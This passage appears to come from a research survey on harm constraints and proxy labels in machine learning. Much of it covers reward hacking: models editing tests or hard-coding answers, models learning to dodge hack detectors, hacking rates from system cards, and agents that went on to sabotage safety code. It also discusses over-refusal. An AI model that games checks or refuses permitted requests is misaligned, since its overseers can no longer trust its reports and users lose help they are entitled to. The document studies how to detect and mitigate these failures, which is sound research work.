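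The gold rating also had flaws. In one group of highly rated stories, 94 percent began with the same line. The gold judge was a model that agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of pairs. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story by the writer trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. So it is unclear whether people would agree that the more accurate judges trained worse writers.

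None of these studies measured harm or used a score as a limit, so their curves cannot predict when a cost model will fail. But they give developers a reason to collect new human labels during training, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows this kind of failure, but that each round helps less than the one before.

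### Toxicity scores and dialect

A harm score's errors may fall mainly on particular groups of people. Before cost models became common, developers often used toxicity classifiers to filter training text or steer a model's output. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes how these classifiers gave higher scores to text with features of African-American English, and so suppressed Black authors' writing more often than other people's.

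Language models trained or steered with such scores inherited the bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification made models worse at predicting text, especially text in African-American English or containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Text with these features was more often labelled toxic in the training data, so a model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding the language of minorities and any mention of them.

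*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. After detoxification, the automatic scores were still much higher for responses to prompts in African-American English than for responses to prompts in white-aligned English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. A developer who tried to close the gap in scores would have been correcting a difference that people did not perceive, and would probably have further harmed speakers of African-American English.

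### Refusal as a label for safety

Developers have also used refusal as the label, counting a model as safe if it refuses requests that look harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes recent findings that refusal training can be shallow, because it teaches the form of a refusal without making the content reliably safe. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a Safe RLHF model was asked how to launder money. It called this illegal and inadvisable, then described moving the money through a series of accounts. A check for disapproving language would count that answer as a refusal.

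The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. On XSTest, people judged that the Safe RLHF model had either refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one for 50 of the 450 prompts.

Over-refusal can cause the harm that the label is supposed to prevent. A parent might ask which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed. If the model refuses because the question mentions poisonous gas, the refusal counts as safe, but the parent may go on to mix the products.

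OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a shift in safety training from judging the user's request to judging the model's response. The training reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but the paper reports similar benefits from controlled experiments.

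A severity penalty distinguishes a small lapse from a dangerous one, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. It still does not settle what counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues also judge responses, but they label any information that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the person asking intends. Under that rule, telling the parent which products not to mix could count as harmful.

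## Proxy gaming by trained models

Developers also train language models with automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. These checks are cheaper than human judgements, but a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task, for example by editing the tests. Proxy gaming means scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve its purpose, and researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy is a training reward.

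### How it differs from a failed constraint

Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that a system can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. Both problems come from a gap between a proxy and its purpose, but they differ in four ways.

| | Failed harm constraint | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What the system maximises | A separate objective, such as profit, within a limit on recorded harm | The proxy itself |
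| Where the pressure comes from | Conflict between the objective and the limit | The reward for raising the proxy |
| Whether the system represents the difference between proxy and purpose | Usually not | Sometimes, but it doesn't have to |
| Whether more capability makes it worse | With a wrong label, better predictions reproduce the error; with a wide search, more gaps come within reach | Often, though training can offset this |

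Many of the failures in earlier sections did not involve gaming. The health algorithm and the arrest-prediction models were given the wrong label before training began, and the gap in predicted grades came from ordinary error minimisation. None of these systems gained anything by moving into cases where the label fails. The haulage company did gain by doing so, and its response to the limit is much closer to reward hacking.

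A model can hack its reward without representing the reward's purpose. For example, it can learn to write longer answers for a higher score without containing any information about why people wanted good answers. Some models do contain this information. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a coding model until it hacked its tests, and the model could still identify the same methods as reward hacks when asked.

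*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that proxy gaming grows with capability. It describes a progression in which models first pad answers with features that raise the score, then take shortcuts that skip the reasoning, then exploit a judge's biases, and finally alter the tests or tools. The evidence only partly supports the link to capability, because some very capable models rarely hack.

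### A task with two rewards

Reward hacking is hard to measure when nobody can compute the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that avoids this difficulty. The model must combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file that tests its answer.

The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original problem. The researchers trained with the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement.

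When the researchers trained eight models directly in this way, only two learned to hack. They then added a common preliminary step, in which a model learns from examples written by a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, which passed because the filter relied on the same proxy.

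After the preliminary step and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96 percent of its answers, although it had not learned to hack without those few examples. Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked under either procedure. In a further experiment with smaller models, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19 percent when 5 percent of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent were.

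The behaviour also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another model judged to be hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Here the models wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. The judge's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human verdicts, so these figures are less exact than those for the arithmetic task.

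Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues describe a November 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. The researchers had given a model information about hacking methods, then trained it in coding environments that the company really used. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a harm test that used only chat prompts would have missed the problem.

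### Penalties, filtering and prompts

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to hacking. All of them brought the hacking rate below 20 percent, but their effects on genuine performance differed.

| Remedy | Problems genuinely solved |
|---|---|
| Remove the hacks from the examples | About 78%, the best result |
| Penalise detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
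| Prompt that forbids changing the tests, lenient version | About 40% |
| Prompt that forbids changing the tests, strict version | Fell to zero |
| Prompt that permits hacking during training, removed afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The strict prompt kept the hacking rate low, but the model stopped solving problems. Anyone who measured only the hacking rate would have thought the prompt was a success.

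The penalty lowers the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, while a failed attempt still earns 0. Suppose a hack always passes the test and a genuine attempt succeeds with probability s. The genuine attempt then has the higher expected reward only if

s > 1 − p.

For genuine attempts to yield more reward than hacking, the model has to solve more than 75 percent of problems when p is 0.25, but only more than 25 percent when p is 0.75. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. They also reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent.

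The remedies involve different kinds of checking. Removing hacks from the examples requires someone to check every answer exactly, but only once. The penalty needs a detector that runs throughout training, although a simple one is enough here. Training on the true reward would require an exact check of every attempt, which is rarely practical outside a toy task.

Hu and colleagues tested whether prohibitions prevent hacking on harder programming problems. They gave four open models prompts that described three ways to fool a test program and ranged from requesting these hacks to forbidding them. They then trained the models for 500 steps, rewarding them for passing the tests. A stricter evaluator, not used in training, checked whether the programs worked. Passes on the ordinary tests rose, while passes on the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed the hacking and made it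 less common, but did not prevent it.

A prompt that forbids a method also describes it, so the prohibition may have given the models the idea. But hacking also emerged in a second experiment, where the prompt did not mention hacking and the models had learned about the testing software from documents earlier in training.

### Penalising gaming is a harm constraint

A developer who penalises detected hacks has created a harm constraint. The harm is gaming, the label is the detector's alarm, and the statistic is the share of attempts that trigger the alarm. The penalty is formally part of the reward, but when a flagged hack earns no more than a failed attempt, the penalty works much like a limit of zero on flagged hacks.

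In Countdown-Code this label catches every hack, because a model can hack only by changing one of the two files, and comparing both with the originals reveals any change. In most other tasks a model can cheat in more ways, and the effect of a penalty then depends on which ones the detector misses.

Two detectors that each catch 95 percent of a model's hacks at the start of training can have different effects on what the model learns. Suppose a flagged hack earns no reward. If the first detector misses 5 percent of hacks at random, a hack earns 5 percent of the full reward on average, and genuine attempts earn more once they succeed more than 5 percent of the time. The second detector always catches hacks that edit the tests, which make up 95 percent of the total, but never catches the other 5 percent, which copy the expected answers into the program. Copying earns the full reward every time,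 so training makes it more common, and the model can end up gaming every problem without being flagged.

Hu and colleagues' label has this kind of gap. It covers only their three known methods, and only in programs that fail the strict evaluator. Some Qwen models passed that evaluator, mainly by writing expected answers into their programs. The published rates of confirmed hacking exclude those programs.

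Experiments with imperfect detectors have had mixed results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models learned to avoid the monitor's alarms and continued to hack, whereas less accurate simulated monitors with unrelated errors worked better. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) kept hacking low in all three training runs by lowering the reward when a detector flagged the model's output. After training, the detectors still recognised nearly all of a fixed set of hacks. Building the penalty directly into the training loss was less reliable. A penalty can therefore work with an imperfect detector, but a high detection rate before training does not guarantee that it will.

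### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model one that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Write p for the share of answers it accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then

p(1 − q).

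The reward depends only on p. If p rises from 50 to 80 percent while q rises from 30 to 60 percent, the reward improves, but the share of correct answers falls from 35 to 32 percent. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ,

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the loss from a growing share of wrong answers, and the right side is the gain from more accepted answers. The process can reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted ones.

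Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's own verdicts cannot guarantee a solution. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The training record looks the same whether A or B is correct, so an update that makes B rarer could be reducing either errors or correct answers. More verdicts from the same verifier do not resolve the ambiguity.

This result concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of errors. Developers often know more, for instance that a genuine solution never needs to edit the tests, but the theorem's point is that such knowledge comes from outside the verifier.

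The remedy uses audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. A correction makes the wrong answers found by audits less likely, without changing how fast total acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so lowering the share of wrong ones without changing the total must raise the share of correct ones.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With a correction based on audits of accepted answers, 97.2 percent were correct when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they covered a quarter.

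The result for partial audits is encouraging, but the task made it easier to achieve. Wrong answers usually came from copying the hint, so the audited errors resembled the unaudited ones. A rare error that no audit sampled might go uncorrected, and the theorem assumes that audits cover all the errors. The experiment's audits were also always right, but human auditors of real harms would make mistakes.

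### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour or a model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

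In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But when the automated cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the slip roads. This sped up traffic on the motorway but stopped the cars behind them from joining it.

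This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, and it doesn't count a mediocre result as hacking. It also allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations the base policy never reaches. The unhackable proxies of Skalse and colleagues must meet a much stricter standard.

The definition leads to a bound on how much damage optimisation can do. Let P be the improvement in proxy reward over the base policy and T the improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

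T ≥ (1/r) · (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound does not apply at all to a policy that does things the base policy never does.

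Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions two policies choose in the same situation, but in long tasks, similar actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy, but took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

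The table shows the true reward from each kind of training, with higher values being better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| With the usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
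| With the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose task, the proxy favoured saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. Training with the new penalty achieved about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, the penalty achieved only about 11 percent. Both figures are for the best penalty strength for each task, and finding that strength required the true reward.

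Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) later trained policies with this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and found that some still reached situations the base policy never did. The method uses a second network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and that network had been trained too little. Training it more reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues also developed an alternative that assumes the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. It had better worst-case results than the original method and competitive ordinary results. The worst-case improvement is partly expected, because the comparison used the same measure that the new method optimises. There is still no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

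Singha reduces the weight of a reward when several estimates of its value disagree or when human annotators do. In simple simulations with artificial annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. It would not have helped with the health algorithm, because nobody disagrees about what a patient's care cost.

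### Rates in newer models

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following hacking rates on tasks with no legitimate solution.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
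| Using a computer | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in all four tests. The prompt reduced its hacking considerably, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks with the prompt than without it. Impossible tasks provide reliable labels because any pass must be a hack, but they do not measure how often a model hacks when a genuine solution exists.

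Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Overall, it showed misaligned behaviour slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 but less often than Mythos 5.

Hu and colleagues showed coding models ten programs written by a model that had learned to hack, then counted how often each model hacked on new problems. The rates were 85 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 77 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Differences this large between capable models suggest that training matters at least as much as capability.

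The trend has not been steady. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Misbehaviour was much rarer in everyday use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the most frequent kind appeared in about 0.25 percent of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff.

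In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation. These flags cover more than reward hacking, and the drop indicates less misbehaviour only if the monitor is equally likely to catch it in both models.

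## How to test and repair a harm constraint

Every harm constraint depends on its label still tracking the harm after a system has been trained to meet the limit. Developers can test whether it does at several stages, from the choice of label to the months after release, but each test misses some failures.

### Choosing who defines the harm

The people who build a model often choose its label. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they make this choice. The interviewers asked the healthcare group to imagine predicting which patients would have high future "medical acuity". That phrase could refer to costs, hospital stays or the number of illnesses, so whoever chooses the data to represent it decides which harms count.

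*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that training objectives and metrics are suitable subjects for collective decisions. *Gender differences in hypoglycaemia in type 1 and insulin-treated type 2 diabetes* (McCarthy, Kent and colleagues, 2026) offers a small example. Its definition of self-reported low blood sugar drew on advice from experts and a patient committee. The definition counts any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL on the person's own device, and also symptoms that go away after the person eats carbohydrate, whatever the reading.

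The choice of label changed the comparison between women and men in a study of 274 people with type 1 diabetes. Sensors whose readings the participants could not see recorded a median of 6.2 episodes of low blood sugar a week for women and 6.5 for men, but women reported 4.3 episodes a week and men 3.3. The study does not establish why. A clinic that used only the sensors would conclude that the two groups had the same problem.

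*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes choosing participants by criteria that include their power, their legitimacy and how much the project could harm them. In its example of a cancer diagnosis system, doctors and data scientists have both power and legitimacy, while patients have less power but could be harmed more by a missed tumour.

Different groups may also want different things. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) uses crowdsourcing to study how people's demographic attributes influence which metrics they prefer for a job-matching system. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) proposes learning reward models from consultation with stakeholders, though these models are also proxies for what people want. Consultation can reveal harms that developers would not have listed, but it can't show whether a label records those harms accurately.

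### Writing the specification

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to produce one.

Experts can write a harm constraint by hand. This works best for narrow requirements, such as preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens. "Harmful advice" is much harder to define, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even if they can't define correct recognition of every object on the road.

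Developers can also have an algorithm learn the specification from human choices or examples. The main difficulty is that several specifications may fit the same data. If every dangerous low that doctors marked happened at night, "low at night" and "low at any time" fit equally well, and more nighttime examples will not show which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the results can depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and that learned models are usually hard to interpret.

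The third option is a deliberately over-cautious rule, which ensures safety but also excludes some safe behaviour. Suppose a simulator's predictions of blood sugar are never wrong by more than 30 mg/dL. Banning any dose predicted to take a patient below 100 mg/dL would then keep everyone at 70 or above. However, patients would spend more time with high blood sugar, and the protection would fail if the simulator were ever wrong by more than 30.

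Learned rules can be readable. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models write their own rules while playing small grid games. Each game had a visible score and a hidden one that measured true performance. After a dangerous step, the model received a warning with no explanation or indication of severity. The model rewrote its rules after every three attempts.

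In one game, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where nobody can get it out, gives a visible score of 45 but a true score of 35. Taking a detour that pushes it sideways gives 43 on both. The model inferred that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and approaching from the west was safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five games.

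Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, the true score fell by 15 percent on average and by 59 percent in the worst-affected game. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more damage, because they leave blind spots, whereas false alarms tend to vary from one attempt to the next. Missed warnings matter more for harm constraints, since most of the labels that failed in earlier sections failed by missing harm. The warnings also came from the true score, which real designers do not have.

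Models given only the visible score sometimes became less safe as they revised their rules. In a boat race, the median true score was 20 for a model with a fixed prompt and −10 for one that revised its rules without receiving safety warnings. However, the second model's prompt stated after every attempt that there had been no safety warnings, even when the model had done something dangerous. That false reassurance may explain part of the decline.

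### Looking for gaps before training

*Ground(less) Truth* recommends the Oracle Test, an easy first check in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what could still go wrong. The test might have shown the health algorithm's developers that even perfect predictions of cost would underestimate the needs of patients who have trouble getting care. It catches only problems that the people running it can think of.

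The same paper offers a more systematic method. Developers draw a diagram of the true outcome, the recorded label, past decisions and the information those decisions were based on, with arrows showing what influences what. The diagram helps them look for five biases. The examples here use an invented hospital that counts a patient as harmed if a glucose monitor records a severely low level.

| Bias | Example |
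|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The monitors read too high |
| Intervention effects | Nurses gave juice to patients who looked unwell, which prevented some lows |
| Selective labels | Patients without monitors have no label |
| Selection bias | Doctors gave monitors mainly to younger patients |
| Confounding | Doctors also considered frailty, which affects the risk of lows but is missing from the records |

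Measurement error can affect any label. The other four biases matter when the decision that a model informs can change the outcome. They need different repairs. Better monitors would correct the readings but would not show what would have happened to patients without the juice. The diagram shows which biases to look for, but not how large they are.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for discriminant validity, one part of construct validity. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture something it is not supposed to capture. The user names at least one permissible outcome, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. The user then tests whether the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

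It first converts the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately, a step called calibration. It then calculates a loss, L, for each outcome, which is larger when the predictions are worse. With one permissible outcome, the starting assumption is

E[L for the impermissible outcome] ≤ E[L for the permissible outcome].

The test starts by assuming that the model is faulty, and the model passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be faulty or there may be too little data. When several outcomes are permissible, the test instead ranks the losses for each person.

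Coston applied the test to a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7 percent of people. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91 percent. A second model, trained to remove information about race, also failed.

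The race results need care because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. Even after calibration, a score with no information would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median first-year grades. Its average log loss, a common measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would seem better predicted only because the groups are so unequal in size, which is the kind of distortion calibration is meant to prevent.

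Other evidence still supports concern about the first model. A randomly chosen white student had an 89 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-white student, and this figure does not depend on the size of the groups. For first-year grades, the chance was only 63 percent. The case against the second model is weaker, since its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, lower than their correlation with any of the permissible outcomes.

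Coston also tested the COMPAS risk scores, with rearrest as the permissible outcome. The scores did not pass the test for age (under 25 or not) or for race, though the result for race was close, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that passing would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime, and that the data leave out defendants who were never released.

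The test therefore detects when a model predicts a named wrong outcome, but it misses bias in the permissible label and wrong outcomes that nobody named. A developer could use the test to check whether a toxicity score predicts a writer's dialect better than it predicts human judgements of harm.

### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis asks how inaccurate a label would have to be before a conclusion changed. Suppose a label catches a share s of real harms and never marks a harmless outcome as harmful. If the recorded rate is r, the true rate is

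h = r/s.

A clinic records lows on 4 percent of days under its old dosing policy and 3 percent under a new one. If s is the share of lows that the monitors catch, the new policy is safer when 3/s_new is less than 4/s_old, or when s_new is more than three-quarters of s_old. If the monitors caught 80 percent of lows under the old policy, they must catch more than 60 percent under the new one. The clinic can then ask whether the new policy might have moved enough lows into unmonitored hours to bring that share to 60 percent or less.

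The calculation gives the break-even point but not the real value of s_new. It also covers only the kind of error the analyst included, so here it would leave out false alarms.

The same amount of label bias can cause more unfairness in some data sets than in others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) increased label bias step by step in several data sets. Unfairness rose faster where other features were strong proxies for a person's group. In two data sets with weak proxies, unfairness did not change significantly even at the maximum bias.

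### Several labels that fail differently

If no label is good enough alone, developers can use two. Suppose one misses a share p₁ of harms, the other misses p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one label misses 10 percent of 1,000 harms and a second misses 5 percent, 5 harms are missed by both when the labels' errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, about 25 are missed by both. If the second label misses only harms that the first also misses, the number is 50, and adding the first label catches no harms beyond those the second already catches.

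*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of language models that judged the same claims. In one comparison, based on the models' internal states, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9 percent, than for same-family pairs, at 9.8 percent. With another way of reading the models' internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Choosing models from different families helped little by itself because the models' individual error rates also mattered.

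Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

A second AI judge is a poor substitute for a different kind of evidence, because it may make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

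Sensors and patients' reports are more promising because they fail for different reasons. A sleeping patient can't report a low, and a sensor cutoff of 70 excludes someone who feels ill at 80. *The impact of hypoglycaemia on daily functioning among adults with diabetes* notes that patients tend to report fewer lows than sensors record, partly because definitions vary. A clinic should constrain each label separately, since averaging them would let a fall in one hide a rise in the other. In a Seldonian algorithm, giving each constraint half of δ keeps the risk of violating at least one of them at or below δ.

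Developers sometimes have to choose among several labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tool for this called AEquity. It estimates how much data an algorithm would need to learn the patterns in each group's records, and the preferred label is the one for which that amount differs least between groups.

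A test of AEquity used the data about medical costs and illness from 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available. When total cost defined high risk, the estimates for Black and White high-risk patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4. When chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore supported the same change of label as Obermeyer and colleagues had.

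This test is useful as an early warning because it needs so few records. But a label can select similar Black and White patients without being valid, as a label assigned by coin toss would. Developers therefore still need a medical reason to believe that the label measures illness.

### Auditing the trained system

After training, someone should measure the harm with a method that was not used in training. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, shows why. It is supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside tests that Liu and colleagues describe in their work on prediction in social systems, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

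An audit's result can depend on how the audit is set up. *ASSERT* (2026) re-ran audits of AI systems while changing one choice at a time, such as the judge or the scoring rule. Under one rule, a conversation failed if it violated any applicable criterion, while under another it failed only if it violated most of them. A conversation that violated two of five criteria would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Auditors can report the range of results across such choices instead of a single figure.

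A small audit can also correct a proxy that covers every case. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, present software that Meta uses for this purpose. One of its methods calculates

corrected estimate = proxy average for all cases + (expert average − proxy average, both in the audited sample).

Experts can rate a random sample of responses to estimate the average difference between real harm and the learned harm score, which is the term missing from the guarantee on learned scores. In the example of the chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, the score averaged −1 and real harm averaged 1.7 higher. Experts who rated a large random sample would find roughly that difference, and adding it to the score would put the chatbot at about 0.7, over the limit of zero. A small sample could miss the problem because dangerous advice made up only 5 percent of responses, so 20 random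 responses would include none about a third of the time.

The correction also fails if the sample is unrepresentative. Meta wanted to estimate the share of scam accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue of suspicious content, and 31.9 percent were scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0 percent. The reweighted sample also showed that the three candidate proxies caught only 17 to 32 percent of scams.

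Without the reweighting, the formula lowered one proxy's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, still more than three times the reweighted figure. Meta rejected all three proxies. Darmon and colleagues call 3.0 percent the best available estimate rather than the true value, because the reviewed accounts were so unlike most others. They also altered the published figures for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.

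The software can also check a proxy for a delayed outcome. Meta compared early predictions of whether customers would fail to pay with the actual results, which took at least 60 days to arrive. The predictions got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons, so Meta uses them to decide whether a change helps, but not to estimate how much it helps.

If an audit finds unrecorded harm, the repair depends on the cause. A label that measures the wrong thing, as the cost label did, needs to be replaced. If the harm is concentrated in a few severe cases, the system needs a constraint on the tail of the harm distribution. If the harm appears only after long training, the system needs a limit on optimisation.

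### When the audit becomes a target

Developers who revise a label after a failed audit normally run the audit again. If they repeat this often enough, they are optimising against the audit, even if nobody intends to cheat.

If developers test enough versions, a faulty one will probably pass by chance, as with repeated runs of a Seldonian algorithm. Coston warns against changing models, features or proxies until a test gives the desired result, and recommends listing all the candidates in advance and using stricter thresholds to account for the number of tests. If failures persist, developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict.

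Stricter thresholds and fresh data do not remove an audit's blind spots. For example, a clinic might audit its insulin dosing policies by interviewing patients, who can't remember episodes of low blood sugar that they slept through. Revised policies that move episodes from day to night will do better in the interviews. After several rounds of revision, the clinic may have a policy that does very well in interviews but causes many dangerous episodes at night.

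The clinic can reserve another measure, such as a week of overnight sensor readings, for the final check and avoid using it to choose between versions. If it later uses those readings to choose a version, it needs a new measure for the final check.

### The objection that every check uses another proxy

One objection is that none of this escapes the original problem, because audits use proxies too. For example, fairness auditors who lack data on race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the resulting differences between groups are mixtures of the true ones. Suppose an algorithm's scores are 10 points lower for Black people than for white people. If 80 percent of the people the auditor classifies as Black are Black, and 10 percent of those classified as white are actually Black, the audit will find a gap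 of only 7 points.

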